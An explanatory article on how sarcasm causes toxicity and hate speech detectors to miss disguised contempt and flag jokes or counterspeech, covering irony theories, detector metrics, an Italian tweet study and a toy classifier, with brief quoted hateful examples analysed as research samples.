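# Sarcasm and errors in toxicity detection

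## What sarcasm is and what a toxicity detector decides

Toxicity detectors are programs that decide whether a comment is abusive or hateful. Publishers and social platforms use them to screen more text than human moderators could read, and researchers use them to measure hostility in online discussion. Sarcasm causes detectors to miss contempt phrased as praise and to flag jokes and honest criticism as toxic.

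A woman who says "Oh good, they've come to help again" about her brothers as they crowd into her kitchen is joking. A tenant who says it when the landlord has sent the same two plumbers for the third time is complaining. Someone who writes it under a news photograph of refugees at a neighbourhood clean-up may well be expressing contempt for refugees. The literal wording sounds friendly in all three cases, but the intended meaning, which is what the author wants the reader to understand, depends on who is speaking and about whom. A detector that receives only the sentence has neither piece of information.

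### Irony, sarcasm, satire and parody

Verbal irony is saying something whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning, and expecting the audience to notice. That expectation separates it from lying. Dictionary definitions tend to require an opposite meaning, but Zeng and Li (2022) report in *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* that linguists have found many ironic remarks with no clear opposite and have several rival theories of how irony works. Situational irony, as when a lifeguard has to be saved from drowning, is different because it doesn't involve a remark.

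Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticizes or mocks, usually at the expense of a target. In *Irony and Thought*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge handbook, Gibbs and Colston suggest irony as the umbrella term for sarcasm, exaggeration, understatement, rhetorical questions and jocularity. Their example of sarcasm is saying "You sure are in a pleasant mood today" to someone who has just been unpleasant. Their example of jocularity is saying "You're such a total failure" to someone who has just achieved an important goal. The second remark is difficult for software because it is literally an insult but is meant as a friendly tease.

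Scholars do not agree on where irony stops and sarcasm starts. *Method, Defining Sarcasm, and the Scope of the Project* (Pawlak, 2022) reserves the word "sarcasm" for normally positive wording that implies a negative evaluation, which would exclude the tease about failure. Other writers in Zeng and Li's survey say that sarcasm attacks the listener's dignity while irony spares it. *The relationship between irony and sarcasm* (Taylor, 2017), a study of how people in Britain and Italy use the two words in conversation, quotes the linguist Salvatore Attardo as saying there is "no consensus on whether irony and sarcasm are essentially the same thing". *Academics vs. American scriptwriters vs. academics* (Dynel, 2017) compares how linguists and ordinary speakers use the labels. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026), which tests how sarcasm affects hate speech detection in Turkish, notes that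 the language has no exact equivalent of "sarcasm".

Most studies treat sarcasm as a subset of irony, the kind that criticizes. This is the more useful convention for toxicity detection because critical irony is the kind that resembles abuse. But computing researchers often use the two words interchangeably, so a dataset of "sarcastic" comments may include friendly teasing.

Satire uses humour or exaggeration to expose or criticise a person, group, institution or belief. It can be sarcastic throughout or not at all. *Parody and Fair Use*, a law review article on copyright, describes parody as a form of satire that works by mimicking another author's work or style. The mimicry matters for detection because a good parody of a bigot will contain much of what the bigot would say.

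### Toxicity and hate speech

Toxicity is rude, disrespectful or abusive content, whoever the target is. The most familiar definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that will probably make someone leave the discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, but a decade of research relies on its scores.

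Hate speech is a narrower category that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as ethnicity, religion or sex. When it does so indirectly, without slurs or open insults, it is called implicit hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, lists sarcasm and irony among the usual ways of expressing it. One of its examples ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race.

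These are working definitions, and there are many others. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) criticizes the way courts, platforms, datasets and researchers use overlapping but non-equivalent notions, so that different teams label effectively the same data "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions of hate speech from papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 building blocks. Their minimal definition requires malevolent content towards a group or individual, motivated by characteristics that its author attributes to the group. Without that motive, the content is only offensive language. Some definitions make an exception for attacks on a person's character, ideas or opinions, and some add that hate speech can be implicit and can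 use irony.

What counts as a mistake depends on which definition of toxicity the detector uses. Suppose someone writes, "Another triumph for the minister, who has now lost the same files twice." A detector of rudeness may be correct to flag this comment. For a detector of hate speech, the flag is a false positive, meaning an acceptable text that the detector flags, because the comment has nothing to do with the minister's group identity. If the writer had hinted that people of the minister's religion always lose things, flagging the comment would be correct under both definitions.

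A single detector can have two definitions of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, compared Jigsaw's public definition with the instructions for the people who labelled its training data. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labellers could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The joke about the lost files is a little rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so a labeller could mark it as toxic even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

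Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four current large language models on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech detectors. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong, compared with about three expected by chance. In 24 of the 26, the text abused an individual or a target outside the protected groups, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such text non-hateful, but the models called it hate speech. Most readers would call it toxic, so these shared errors largely reflect a disagreement over what the test is supposed to measure.

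Putting the definition in the prompt does not reliably help. HateCheck's definition covers national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. When Wang and Song added it to the prompt, one model, Hy4 Preview, let through 13 hostile statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the ground that immigrants were not listed. The definition does list sex, but two of the models still missed hateful statements about women that they caught when the target was another group. Melis and colleagues also had uneven results with three smaller models. A more detailed definition reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others, depending on the model and the dataset.

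### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) examined 110 million messages from the social network Parler and counted any message with at least one term from a dictionary of slurs as hate speech. This method takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it ignores everything else in the message.

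An encoder classifier is a language model such as BERT that developers train further on labelled examples to output a category or score for a new text. It uses the whole wording of the text, not just individual words. Which texts it classifies as hateful depends on the examples and who labelled them.

In zero-shot classification, a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, judges a text from instructions, without training examples. A typical prompt, from *Noisy but Valid* (2026), lists the conditions a tweet must meet to count as hate speech, adds that "Offensive language is not hate speech", and requires a single digit in reply. Anyone can change the definition by editing the prompt, but the HateCheck results suggest that the model may not apply it evenly.

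Any of the three can in principle take a conversation as input, but each usually receives a single comment. Perspective API receives no information about who is writing, to whom, or in reply to what, and it scores only the first 501 characters.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text gets flagged. In the Parler study's examples, Detoxify, a publicly available classifier, gave "Time to boycott Amazon" a score of 0.10, "Catch them and throw them all in prison" 0.51, and a crude message calling a named person a liar 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the prison comment, but a threshold of 0.7 would not.

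The score isn't a reliable measure of how bad a comment is. In their review of Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real comment section resembles. Researchers also often don't report which threshold they used.

Once a threshold is set, every decision falls into one of four categories. The invented counts below are for a detector that has processed 1,000 comments.

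| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |

A false negative is a harmful text that the detector lets through. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.71 here. F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it does not show which of the two errors a system is making.

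The base rate, the share of all texts that are harmful, is 10% in the table, but it may be far lower in real comment sections. If only 1% of 10,000 comments are harmful, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate will correctly flag 80 comments and wrongly flag 495. Its precision drops from 64% to about 14%. Precision on a test set where half the texts are hateful is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent users a platform would wrongly flag.

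These numbers also depend on the definition of harm. Suppose the table describes a hate speech detector, and 30 of its 45 false positives are rude remarks about politicians. If the goal were to catch toxicity instead, those 30 would count as true positives. Assuming the detector missed no similar remarks, the same detector's precision would rise to 88% and its false-positive rate would fall below 2%.

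### Hateful or not, sarcastic or not

Measuring how sarcasm affects a detector requires separating its effect from the ordinary difficulty of recognising hate. Metin and Keküllüoğlu do this with two yes-or-no labels on every text, one for hate speech and one for sarcasm, which gives four combinations. The examples below are invented, as are the Norlanders, a people who run a bakery.

| | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic |
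|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | "The Norlander bakery closes at four, which is too early for me." | "The Norlander bakery closes at four. Perfect, nobody wants bread after work." |
| Hateful | "Norlanders are lazy and shouldn't have shops here." | "Open until four! That's a long day, for a Norlander." |

The top-right cell is benign sarcasm, which is sarcastic text whose intended meaning breaks no rule on hate or abuse, whether it is a joke or a sharp complaint. The bottom-right cell is hateful sarcasm, whose intended meaning is hostile to a protected group. Both remarks about the bakery mention the Norlanders, have a pleased tone, and contain no insult. A reader can tell them apart only by working out what each implies. One implies that the shop should stay open later, and the other that Norlanders are idle.

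Metin and Keküllüoğlu told their annotators to reconstruct the intended claim of a sarcastic entry, then ask whether that claim was hostile, demeaning or exclusionary towards a group. Their entries come from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site where users post under shared titles. Under a title about whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, a user replied that minibus and taxi drivers do. The annotators marked the reply as sarcastic and not hateful. Under another title, about an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians, a user wrote with apparent sympathy that the newcomers were tired from the war and deserved a little time by the sea. The annotators marked this entry as sarcastic and hateful.

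A false positive can occur only in the top row of the grid and a false negative only in the bottom row, so the two sarcastic cells test for opposite errors. The non-sarcastic cells are for comparison. If a detector misses both hateful sarcasm and plain hate on the same subjects, sarcasm may not be the cause.

A sarcastic insult to one named person fits the grid badly. Under the group-based rule it is not hateful, however vicious it is, and Metin and Keküllüoğlu left such entries out of their test set. For a toxicity detector, the rows would have to be "abusive" and "not abusive" instead, and the joke about the minister's lost files might then change rows.

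## How the same sarcastic devices serve mockery, humour and criticism

Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have three main accounts of how people work out what an ironic remark implies. The accounts differ on what the hearer looks for, but in all three the hearer needs information that is not in the sentence.

### What a hearer has to work out

Suppose someone posts "Terrifying people, the Norlanders. One of them sold me a bun" under a news story about a bakery. Most readers will see that the commenter is laughing at people who fear Norlanders.

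The philosopher Paul Grice thought that ironic speakers convey the opposite of what they say. Giora (1995), in *On Irony and Negation*, explains Grice's reasoning with the remark "What a lovely party!", made at a lousy one. Grice assumed that people in conversation normally try to tell the truth, so a hearer who notices that the remark is blatantly false drops the literal meaning and looks for something else the speaker could want to convey, here that the party is lousy. This takes two steps, so irony should be harder to understand than plain speech. The hearer also has to know what the party is like to notice that the remark is false.

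On Grice's account, the bun comment means "Norlanders are not terrifying". That is right, but it leaves out the people the author is mocking. The account is harder to apply to irony that contains no falsehood. *Where is the humor in verbal irony?* gives the example of someone saying "I love drivers who signal before turning" just after a driver has failed to signal. The speaker does love such drivers, but the remark is still ironic.

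Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought, attributes it to someone else, and shows disdain for it. "What a lovely party!" echoes what the guests had hoped to be saying by now, and the bun comment echoes the view of some nervous townspeople. On this account, the hearer has to identify whose thought it is and notice that the speaker rejects it. In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) used a reading comprehension test to compare this idea with the opposite-meaning account. If irony is an echo, readers should need something earlier in the story for the speaker to echo, which the opposite-meaning account doesn't require. The researchers concluded that the opposite-meaning account is inadequate.

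Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig described irony as pretence. As Giora (1998) explains in *Irony*, the speaker pretends to address an imaginary listener who might take the words at face value, and expects the real audience to see through the act. In the bun comment, the writer plays a frightened villager, and the hearer has to recognise that this is a character. Online, there is often a real listener who takes the words at face value, such as a stranger who hasn't seen the news story. A detector that scores the comment alone is in much the same position.

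The echo idea also helps to explain why friendly insults are misunderstood more easily than sarcastic praise. In *How to Be Sarcastic* (1989), Kreuz and Glucksberg point out that social norms and expectations are almost always positive, so "Lovely weather" in a storm alludes to something everybody already has in mind. A negative remark has no such expectation to allude to, so the listener needs a specific earlier event or an obvious victim to recognise the sarcasm. Their three experiments, which used stories with and without victims, supported this. *Sarcasm and emoticons* (Filik, Țurcan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of such an earlier event. A player claims to be hopeless at tennis, then wins an important competition, and a friend says, "You're such a terrible tennis player!" The remark is a compliment because it echoes the player's claim, and without that claim it would be an insult.

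Matthews and colleagues argue in *The Roles of Politeness* that ironic criticism uses polite wording, while an ironic compliment breaks the norm of politeness to say something nice. They therefore expect ironic compliments to be rarer and harder to understand.

### Five devices, two uses each

Sarcastic writers use a fairly small set of devices. Each invented pair below repeats the same device and most of the same wording in two different situations.

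Mock praise is positive wording for something the speaker thinks is bad. A woman tells her brother, an accountant who has left his own tax return until the last night, "Well done, you filled in the form all by yourself." She is teasing him about a habit they both know. A clerk who says the same thing to every Norlander at the counter, and nobody else, is implying that Norlanders are slow.

Mock politeness is courtesy that the occasion does not call for. A student asks a flatmate who has spent the day on the sofa, "Would Your Majesty like the curtains drawn?" A commenter writes under a story about a refugee hostel, "Would our honoured guests like the curtains drawn?" The student implies that the flatmate is being lazy today, and the commenter implies that refugees live in luxury at other people's expense.

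Mock sympathy works the same way. *The expression of hate speech against Afro-descendant, Roma, and LGBTQ+ communities* (Carvalho, Caled and colleagues, 2024) examines 20,590 comments on Portuguese YouTube videos. One commenter pretends to pity the poor "market vendors" who will lose their benefits. "Market vendors" refers to Roma, and the comment contains no insulting word but relies on the stereotype that they are lazy and live off the state.

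The size of an exaggerated claim shows that the speaker doesn't mean it literally. "We have half the northern hemisphere staying this weekend" is a fond remark from a host with a large family. "They have half the northern hemisphere staying again", said about the Norlanders next door, suggests that there are too many of them. Some researchers would not call either remark ironic. Wilson, in *Irony, Hyperbole, Jokes and Banter*, objects that experimenters have treated exaggeration, banter, understatement, jokes and rhetorical questions as irony, although most uses of them have none of its distinctive features. This distinction matters less to moderators than to theorists of irony, because an exaggeration can be derisive without being ironic.

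Rhetorical questions make a point without calling for an answer. *Playful and Aggressive Use of Irony* (2011), a set of conference slides, describes them as implying "either a humorous or critical assertion". "Who needs a lock on the shed with a dog like ours?" is humorous if the dog wags its tail at every stranger. "Who needs a lock on the shed with neighbours like ours?" implies that the neighbours steal, and if those neighbours are the only Norlanders in the street, many readers will take this as a claim about Norlanders.

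Feigned ignorance is pretending not to know something obvious. A father says to a small boy with crumbs on his chin, "I wonder who could possibly have eaten the last biscuit." A man says the same words in an office kitchen as the only Norlander on the staff walks in. He has no evidence, and he is inviting his colleagues to conclude that the Norlander ate it.

The target changes in every pair, but the implied claim matters more to whether a remark is hateful. "Who needs a lock on the shed with a police force like ours?" has a new target and makes a serious complaint, yet it breaks no rule on hate or abuse. The benign remarks are about what one person, dog or institution does, whereas the derisive ones treat a bad trait as belonging to a whole people. *Covert hate speech*, a study of Greek and Greek Cypriot comments from 2015 and 2016, found that commenters used irony to insult or humiliate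 people because of their ethnicity, to stir up bad feeling against them, and to spread beliefs that could justify mistreating them.

The relationship affects whether anyone hears the derisive claim. The brother knows that his sister doesn't think he is stupid, but a stranger at a counter has no such assurance. Software has trouble with this too. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked five large language models from 2024 and 2025 to sort lines of comedy dialogue into seven types of sarcasm or none. In one scene, a man catches his friend in a fib about walking a dog and asks whether the walk went down Liars' Lane, "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The annotators had marked the line as not sarcastic, but all the models called it "obnoxious" sarcasm, the category for rude or provocative remarks aimed at others. Gao and colleagues attributed this to the models relying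 on surface features such as exaggeration rather than on the playful tone.

### Does irony soften criticism or sharpen it?

Psychologists have found sarcastic criticism nastier than plain criticism in some studies and gentler in others. Moderators would have reason to treat sarcasm as an aggravating feature if it is nastier, and to go easier on it if it is gentler.

Dews and Winner (1995), in *Muting the Meaning*, gave participants short stories that ended with either a literal or an ironic insult. Participants rated the ironic insults as less critical and the speakers as less annoyed. According to Dews and Winner's tinge hypothesis, the positive words of an ironic insult automatically colour the hearer's impression of the criticism. Dews, Kaplan and Winner (1995), in *Why not say it directly?*, described other benefits of irony: it can be funny, show self-control and protect the relationship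 between speaker and listener. Jorgensen (1996), in *The functions of sarcastic irony in speech*, found that sarcasm can save face, especially when the criticism is trivial. For example, "Lovely parking", said about a slightly crooked car, allows the driver to laugh.

Colston came to the opposite conclusion in *Salting a Wound or Sugaring a Pill* (1997). In four experiments, undergraduates rated how much condemnation a critical remark expressed. A typical remark was "Nice shot", said to a teammate whose missed free throw had just lost the game. In many cases, the irony made the condemnation stronger.

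Boylan's master's thesis, *Pragmatics of Ironic Criticism* (2011), examined why the experiments disagree. Dews and Winner's participants heard six-sentence scenarios told in the third person, with an angry voice for literal insults and a nasal, mocking one for ironic insults. Colston's participants read three-sentence scenarios in the first person and had to imagine the tone. Tone of voice could therefore explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because later studies that used only written scenarios have also found both effects.

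People also judge an ironic remark differently depending on their point of view. Boylan describes a study from 2000 in which Toplak and Katz asked people to read the same ironic remark as the speaker, the target or an uninvolved third party. Those who read it as the speaker found it less negative than those who read it as the target. Those who read it as outsiders saw it as a sign of a poor relationship. This matters for detectors because the people who label comments for them are usually outsiders.

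In a 2003 experiment by Ivanko and Pexman, also covered in Boylan's review, ironic criticism seemed more mocking and less polite when the event was clearly bad, such as a poor exam grade, than when it was only mildly disappointing. Literal criticism showed no such difference.

Reviewers disagree about what some studies found. Boylan lists a 2011 study by Bowes and Katz among those in which irony softened criticism, while Filik and colleagues list it among those in which irony sharpened it. Bowes and Katz used 13 rating scales from earlier research, which they reduced statistically to four factors: harm to the victim, the speaker's mix of humour and aggression, how effectively the criticism hurts, and the closeness of the relationship. These factors accounted for 67% of the variation in the ratings. Because the study covers four factors and more than one point of view, it can support either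 conclusion. For example, participants found both ironic and literal criticism fairly impolite, but more so when they took the victim's point of view.

Boylan's experiments support this reading. In the first, 64 students imagined a close friend in 24 situations, such as getting lost in a building. Each situation ended with a remark that was either literal ("You have a weak sense of direction") or ironic ("You have a strong sense of direction"), sometimes with an exaggerating word such as "absolutely". Half the students rated what they would intend by the remark, and the other half how the friend would take it. A second study set the remarks in an argument between friends. Overall, students found the ironic remarks more mocking than the literal ones, but also funnier, more polite and less negative. Whether irony softened a remark did not depend on exaggeration or on whether students rated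 the intention or the friend's impression.

In the first study, ratings of politeness and mockery were almost uncorrelated, so a remark could easily be high on both. Researchers who measure politeness will therefore tend to find that irony softens criticism, while those who measure mockery will tend to find that irony sharpens it. Definitions of toxicity involve a similar distinction. "Rude" is partly a judgement about manners, which sarcasm maintains, while "demeaning" is a judgement about the author's opinion of the target, which sarcasm can make clearer.

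Filik and colleagues asked 144 students to rate how the recipient of a text message would feel, from 1 (very negative) to 8 (very positive). The messages included "I see the diet is going well", sent to a woman who had put on a lot of weight, and a literal version that said "badly". The sarcastic criticism scored about 0.8 points higher than the literal one. When the woman had lost weight, the sarcastic compliment "I see the diet is going badly" scored 1.6 to 2 points lower than the literal one. Adding a wink or a tongue-out face to the literal criticism raised its score by 0.7 or 0.8 points, about as much as sarcasm did.

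In real conversation, the effect of sarcasm depends a lot on who is talking. Gibbs (2000), in *Irony in talk among friends*, recorded 62 ten-minute conversations between college students and their friends. Irony occurred in 8% of the turns, in the form of jocularity, sarcasm, exaggeration, rhetorical questions and understatement. Boylan cites later work by Pexman and Zvaigzne, who found that people judge ironic criticism as funnier and more teasing when the speakers are close. Filik's woman on a diet, Boylan's lost friend and Colston's basketball player all hear a remark about themselves from someone they know. The findings may not apply to a stranger's sarcasm about an ethnic group, where the people under attack aren't part of the conversation.

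### Hostility as a cue in 4,849 Italian tweets

Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues (2021), in *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, looked for a link between sarcasm and hostility in public posts. They used IronITA, a set of 4,849 Italian tweets from a 2018 competition for irony detectors. A corpus for studying hate speech against Roma, immigrants and Muslims supplied 1,740 of the tweets, and the other 3,109 came from collections about school reform, politics and more general topics.

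Annotators marked each tweet as ironic or not, and each ironic tweet as sarcastic or not. In one tweet marked sarcastic, the writer said "we're handing Italy over to foreigners" and thanked the state for it. In another, marked ironic but not sarcastic, the writer complained about public school money going to private schools and added "This is the good school!" Both writers pretend to approve of a policy they dislike, so they use much the same device.

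The distinction was hard to apply. Two pairs of native speakers, all specialists in figurative language, labelled half of the tweets each, then re-judged those on which the other pair had disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.56 for tweets from ordinary sources and 0.52 for those from the hate speech corpus. The organisers discarded 131 tweets on which the annotators still disagreed, so the dataset lacks the most ambiguous cases.

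The tweets from the hate speech corpus also had yes-or-no labels for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes, and a tweet could be marked yes for some and no for others. For example, one sarcastic tweet that proposes bringing some Christmas warmth to a Roma camp, with petrol and matches, is labelled hateful and aggressive but not offensive or stereotyping.

Frenda and colleagues used Yule's Q to measure how strongly each label was associated with sarcasm. Q runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. It rescales the odds ratio *r*, so if the odds of one label are *r* times as high when the other is present, then Q = (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1).

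| | Hate speech | Aggressiveness | Offensiveness | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Non-sarcastic irony | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

A Q of 0.59 means the odds of sarcasm were nearly four times as high for aggressive tweets as for the rest. For hate speech, they were about twice as high. The two negative values are too close to zero to be statistically significant, so non-sarcastic irony was no more common in aggressive or hateful tweets than in others. However, it was linked to offensiveness slightly more strongly than sarcasm was.

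Some of this pattern follows from the annotation scheme, which defined sarcasm as the crudest and sharpest form of irony, motivated by negativity and intended to criticise and hurt. Annotators following this definition will label an ironic tweet sarcastic partly because it is aggressive. The figures therefore describe sarcasm only in this narrow, hurtful sense, and do not show whether people who use irony to criticise are usually hostile.

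The device was a much weaker guide to whether a tweet was sarcastic. The annotators also recorded the devices used in the ironic tweets from ordinary sources. Among the 251 such tweets in the test set, rhetorical questions appeared in 14 sarcastic tweets and 15 non-sarcastic ones. False assertions, which are closely related to feigned ignorance, appeared in 11 sarcastic tweets and 14 non-sarcastic ones. Euphemism was more common in sarcastic tweets (15 against 11), and exaggeration was more common in non-sarcastic ones (11 against 4). Over the whole dataset, sarcasm had a significant but modest association with euphemism and false assertion, and no significant association with exaggeration or rhetorical questions.

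Seven teams entered the competition, and four tried to separate sarcasm from other irony. Their classifiers predate today's large language models. Frenda and colleagues took the three best systems and looked for test tweets that all three got wrong or all three got right.

| Test tweets | Number | All three wrong | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, ordinary sources | 111 | 66 | 0 |
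| Sarcastic, hate speech corpus | 105 | 16 | 19 |
| Other irony, ordinary sources | 140 | 0 | 91 |
| Other irony, hate speech corpus | 79 | 4 | 31 |

All three systems missed 59% of the sarcastic tweets from ordinary sources, compared with 15% of those from the hate speech corpus. No sarcastic tweet from the ordinary sources was recognised by all three. The difficulty was mostly with sarcasm rather than irony in general. On the simpler task of telling ironic tweets from the rest, the three best systems all missed only 28 of 435 ironic tweets.

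All three systems got the same 88 test tweets wrong, counting two non-ironic ones that the table leaves out. Annotators had disagreed about only 4 of the 88, so unclear labels do not explain the errors. Many of the missed tweets depend on knowledge of the world. One says that a minister called Frattini has put his holiday photos on the ministry's website, and that the author's favourite is the one of him at his desk. No word in the tweet is hostile, and to get the joke a reader has to know that a desk is a strange place for a holiday photo and infer that the minister treats his job as a holiday.

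Frenda and colleagues conclude that hostility leads systems to classify a text as ironic or sarcastic. The clearest support comes from the irony task, where all three systems wrongly labelled 7 of 24 aggressive non-ironic tweets in the hate speech corpus as ironic (29%), compared with 16 of 96 non-aggressive ones (17%). The systems had apparently learned to associate plain anger with irony.

Their own breakdown of the hate speech corpus gives mixed results for sarcasm. If the systems recognised sarcasm by its hostility, they should have missed fewer of the hostile tweets. But all three missed 5 of the 26 sarcastic tweets that were hate speech (19%) and 11 of the 79 that were not (14%). They also missed 8 of the 44 aggressive tweets (18%) and 8 of the 61 others (13%). Offensive tweets were easier (3 of 38 missed, against 13 of 67), as were tweets with stereotypes (5 of 48, against 11 of 57).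 These numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that the systems were responding to hate or aggression.

The training data suggest a simpler explanation. About 33% of the training tweets from the hate speech corpus were sarcastic, compared with 17% of the others. Among ironic tweets alone, the shares were 63% and 35%. A system could therefore do fairly well by learning that irony is probably sarcasm when it is about Roma, immigrants or Muslims, but probably not when it is about schools or politicians. Consistent with this, the systems were much better at recognising non-sarcastic irony in tweets from ordinary sources, where it was the more common kind. Subject matter and hostility are hard to separate in this dataset because nearly all the tweets with hostility labels are about the same few groups.

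A detector that links sarcasm to Roma, immigrants or Muslims is risky for moderation, because treating all sarcasm about these groups as hate speech would have misclassified most of it in the test set. Of the 105 sarcastic test tweets from the hate speech corpus, 26 (25%) were hate speech, compared with 22 of the 120 non-ironic tweets (18%).

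## Why literal wording misleads word lists and trained classifiers

Sarcastic writers use words contrary to their usual sense, praising people to express contempt and insulting them as a joke. Word lists and trained classifiers depend on how words are usually used, much as the systems in the Italian competition apparently relied on a tweet's subject. This leads them to miss abuse and raise false alarms, as the arithmetic of a very small classifier shows.

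### A classifier with three words

Suppose a newspaper trains a logistic classifier to flag toxic comments. The classifier has a weight for each word and a constant called the bias. It adds the weights of the words in a comment to the bias, then turns the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and higher sums give higher scores.

In this invented example, the bias is −2, "idiot" has a weight of +3, and "wonderful" and "love" each have a weight of −1. All other words have a weight of 0. The newspaper flags any comment that scores above 0.5.

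| Comment | Sum | Score | Classifier's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bakery opens at nine." | −2 | 0.12 | Let through | Let through |
| "You're the idiot for not reading the manual." | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 | Flag | Flag |
| "Wonderful. I love how the Norlanders managed to open before noon." | −2 − 1 − 1 = −4 | 0.02 | Let through | Flag |
| "Sure, I'm the idiot for reading the manual." | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 | Flag | Let through |
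| "Yes, every Norlander is an idiot. That's why my uncle trusts one with his taxes." | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 | Flag | Let through |

The last three comments cause errors for different reasons. The mock praise is a false negative because its friendly words lower the score, although the writer means that Norlanders are lazy. The joke about the manual is a false positive because it contains an insult, which raises the score, although the speaker is only complaining that people laughed at him. The remark about taxes is also a false positive, because the writer repeats a prejudice in full to ridicule it.

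Moving the threshold would not help. The mock praise scores lower than the statement about opening hours, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag that statement and every other comment that contains none of the three words. The joke about the manual has the same score as the real insult, so no threshold can separate them.

Changing the weights would not help much either. A comment whose only weighted word is "wonderful" has a sum of −3 and a score of about 0.05, or 1 in 21. If that score matches the training data, about 20 of every 21 such comments were harmless, so the negative weight is correct on average. Flagging the toxic one would require raising the weight of "wonderful" above +2, and the classifier would then flag all 21.

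A word list that contains only "idiot" makes the same five decisions as the classifier, but the two methods differ on comments that mix insults with praise. "You wonderful idiot, I love you" has a sum of −1 and a score of 0.27. The word list flags it, while the classifier correctly lets it through. However, the classifier also lets through the sarcastic insult "What a wonderful idiot. I'd love to watch him try to read", which has the same score.

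### Repeating a prejudice to ridicule it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who says "Norlanders are idiots" is using the words, while someone who says "My neighbour keeps saying that Norlanders are idiots" is mentioning them. On Sperber and Wilson's account of irony as an echo, an ironic speaker also mentions somebody else's thought, but without a phrase like "my neighbour keeps saying" to attribute it.

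Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often detectors confuse use with mention in counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hateful or misleading claims. For hate speech, they paired hateful statements with replies written by human experts. One reply traces the charge that Jews are greedy by birth to medieval stereotypes. Perspective API's toxicity model wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo 11% and GPT-4 9%.

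The false alarms were more common where a model had failed to recognise a mention. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies to hate speech and misinformation in which it had separately mistaken mention for use, and 5% of the other replies.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes a harder version of the test, with 173 cases that each quote a hateful statement in full and then condemn it as hurtful or wrong. Two BERT classifiers got 27% and 33% of these cases right, and Perspective API, a commercial service, got 16%. Another commercial service, SiftNinja, got 80% right, but only because it rarely flagged anything. It caught just 8% of explicit statements of hatred.

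Perspective API did far worse on HateCheck than on the experts' replies, probably because the replies repeat less of the statements they answer. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, the longest run of words shared by a reply and the original statement averaged 3.4 words.

All these writers condemn the prejudice openly, using words such as "charge" or "hurtful". The remark about the taxes has no such word, so it is probably harder to classify. HateCheck can't be used to test this because Röttger and colleagues left humour out. They included only cases on which their sources broadly agreed, and the people they interviewed, who worked for organisations that deal with online hate, disagreed about when a joke is hateful, which one called "a value judgment thing".

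### What a contextual encoder adds

Encoder classifiers such as BERT split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. Successive layers adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so a word does not have a fixed weight. "Idiot" has a different representation after "I'm the" than after "you're the", and the model can in principle separate the two remarks about the manual.

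The last step works much like the toy classifier. *ToXCL* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects implicit hate speech and explains what it implies. Its encoder averages the numbers for all the tokens and passes the result through a single layer of weights. These weights apply to features the model has learned from whole sentences, while the toy classifier's weights apply to single words.

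HateCheck shows that trained classifiers can separate harmless swearing from hateful swearing, which a list of swear words would treat alike. Röttger and colleagues' two BERT classifiers let through 99% and 100% of cases with harmless swearing, such as a wish to leave a place, and caught 83% and 73% of cases in which swearing accompanied hatred of a group.

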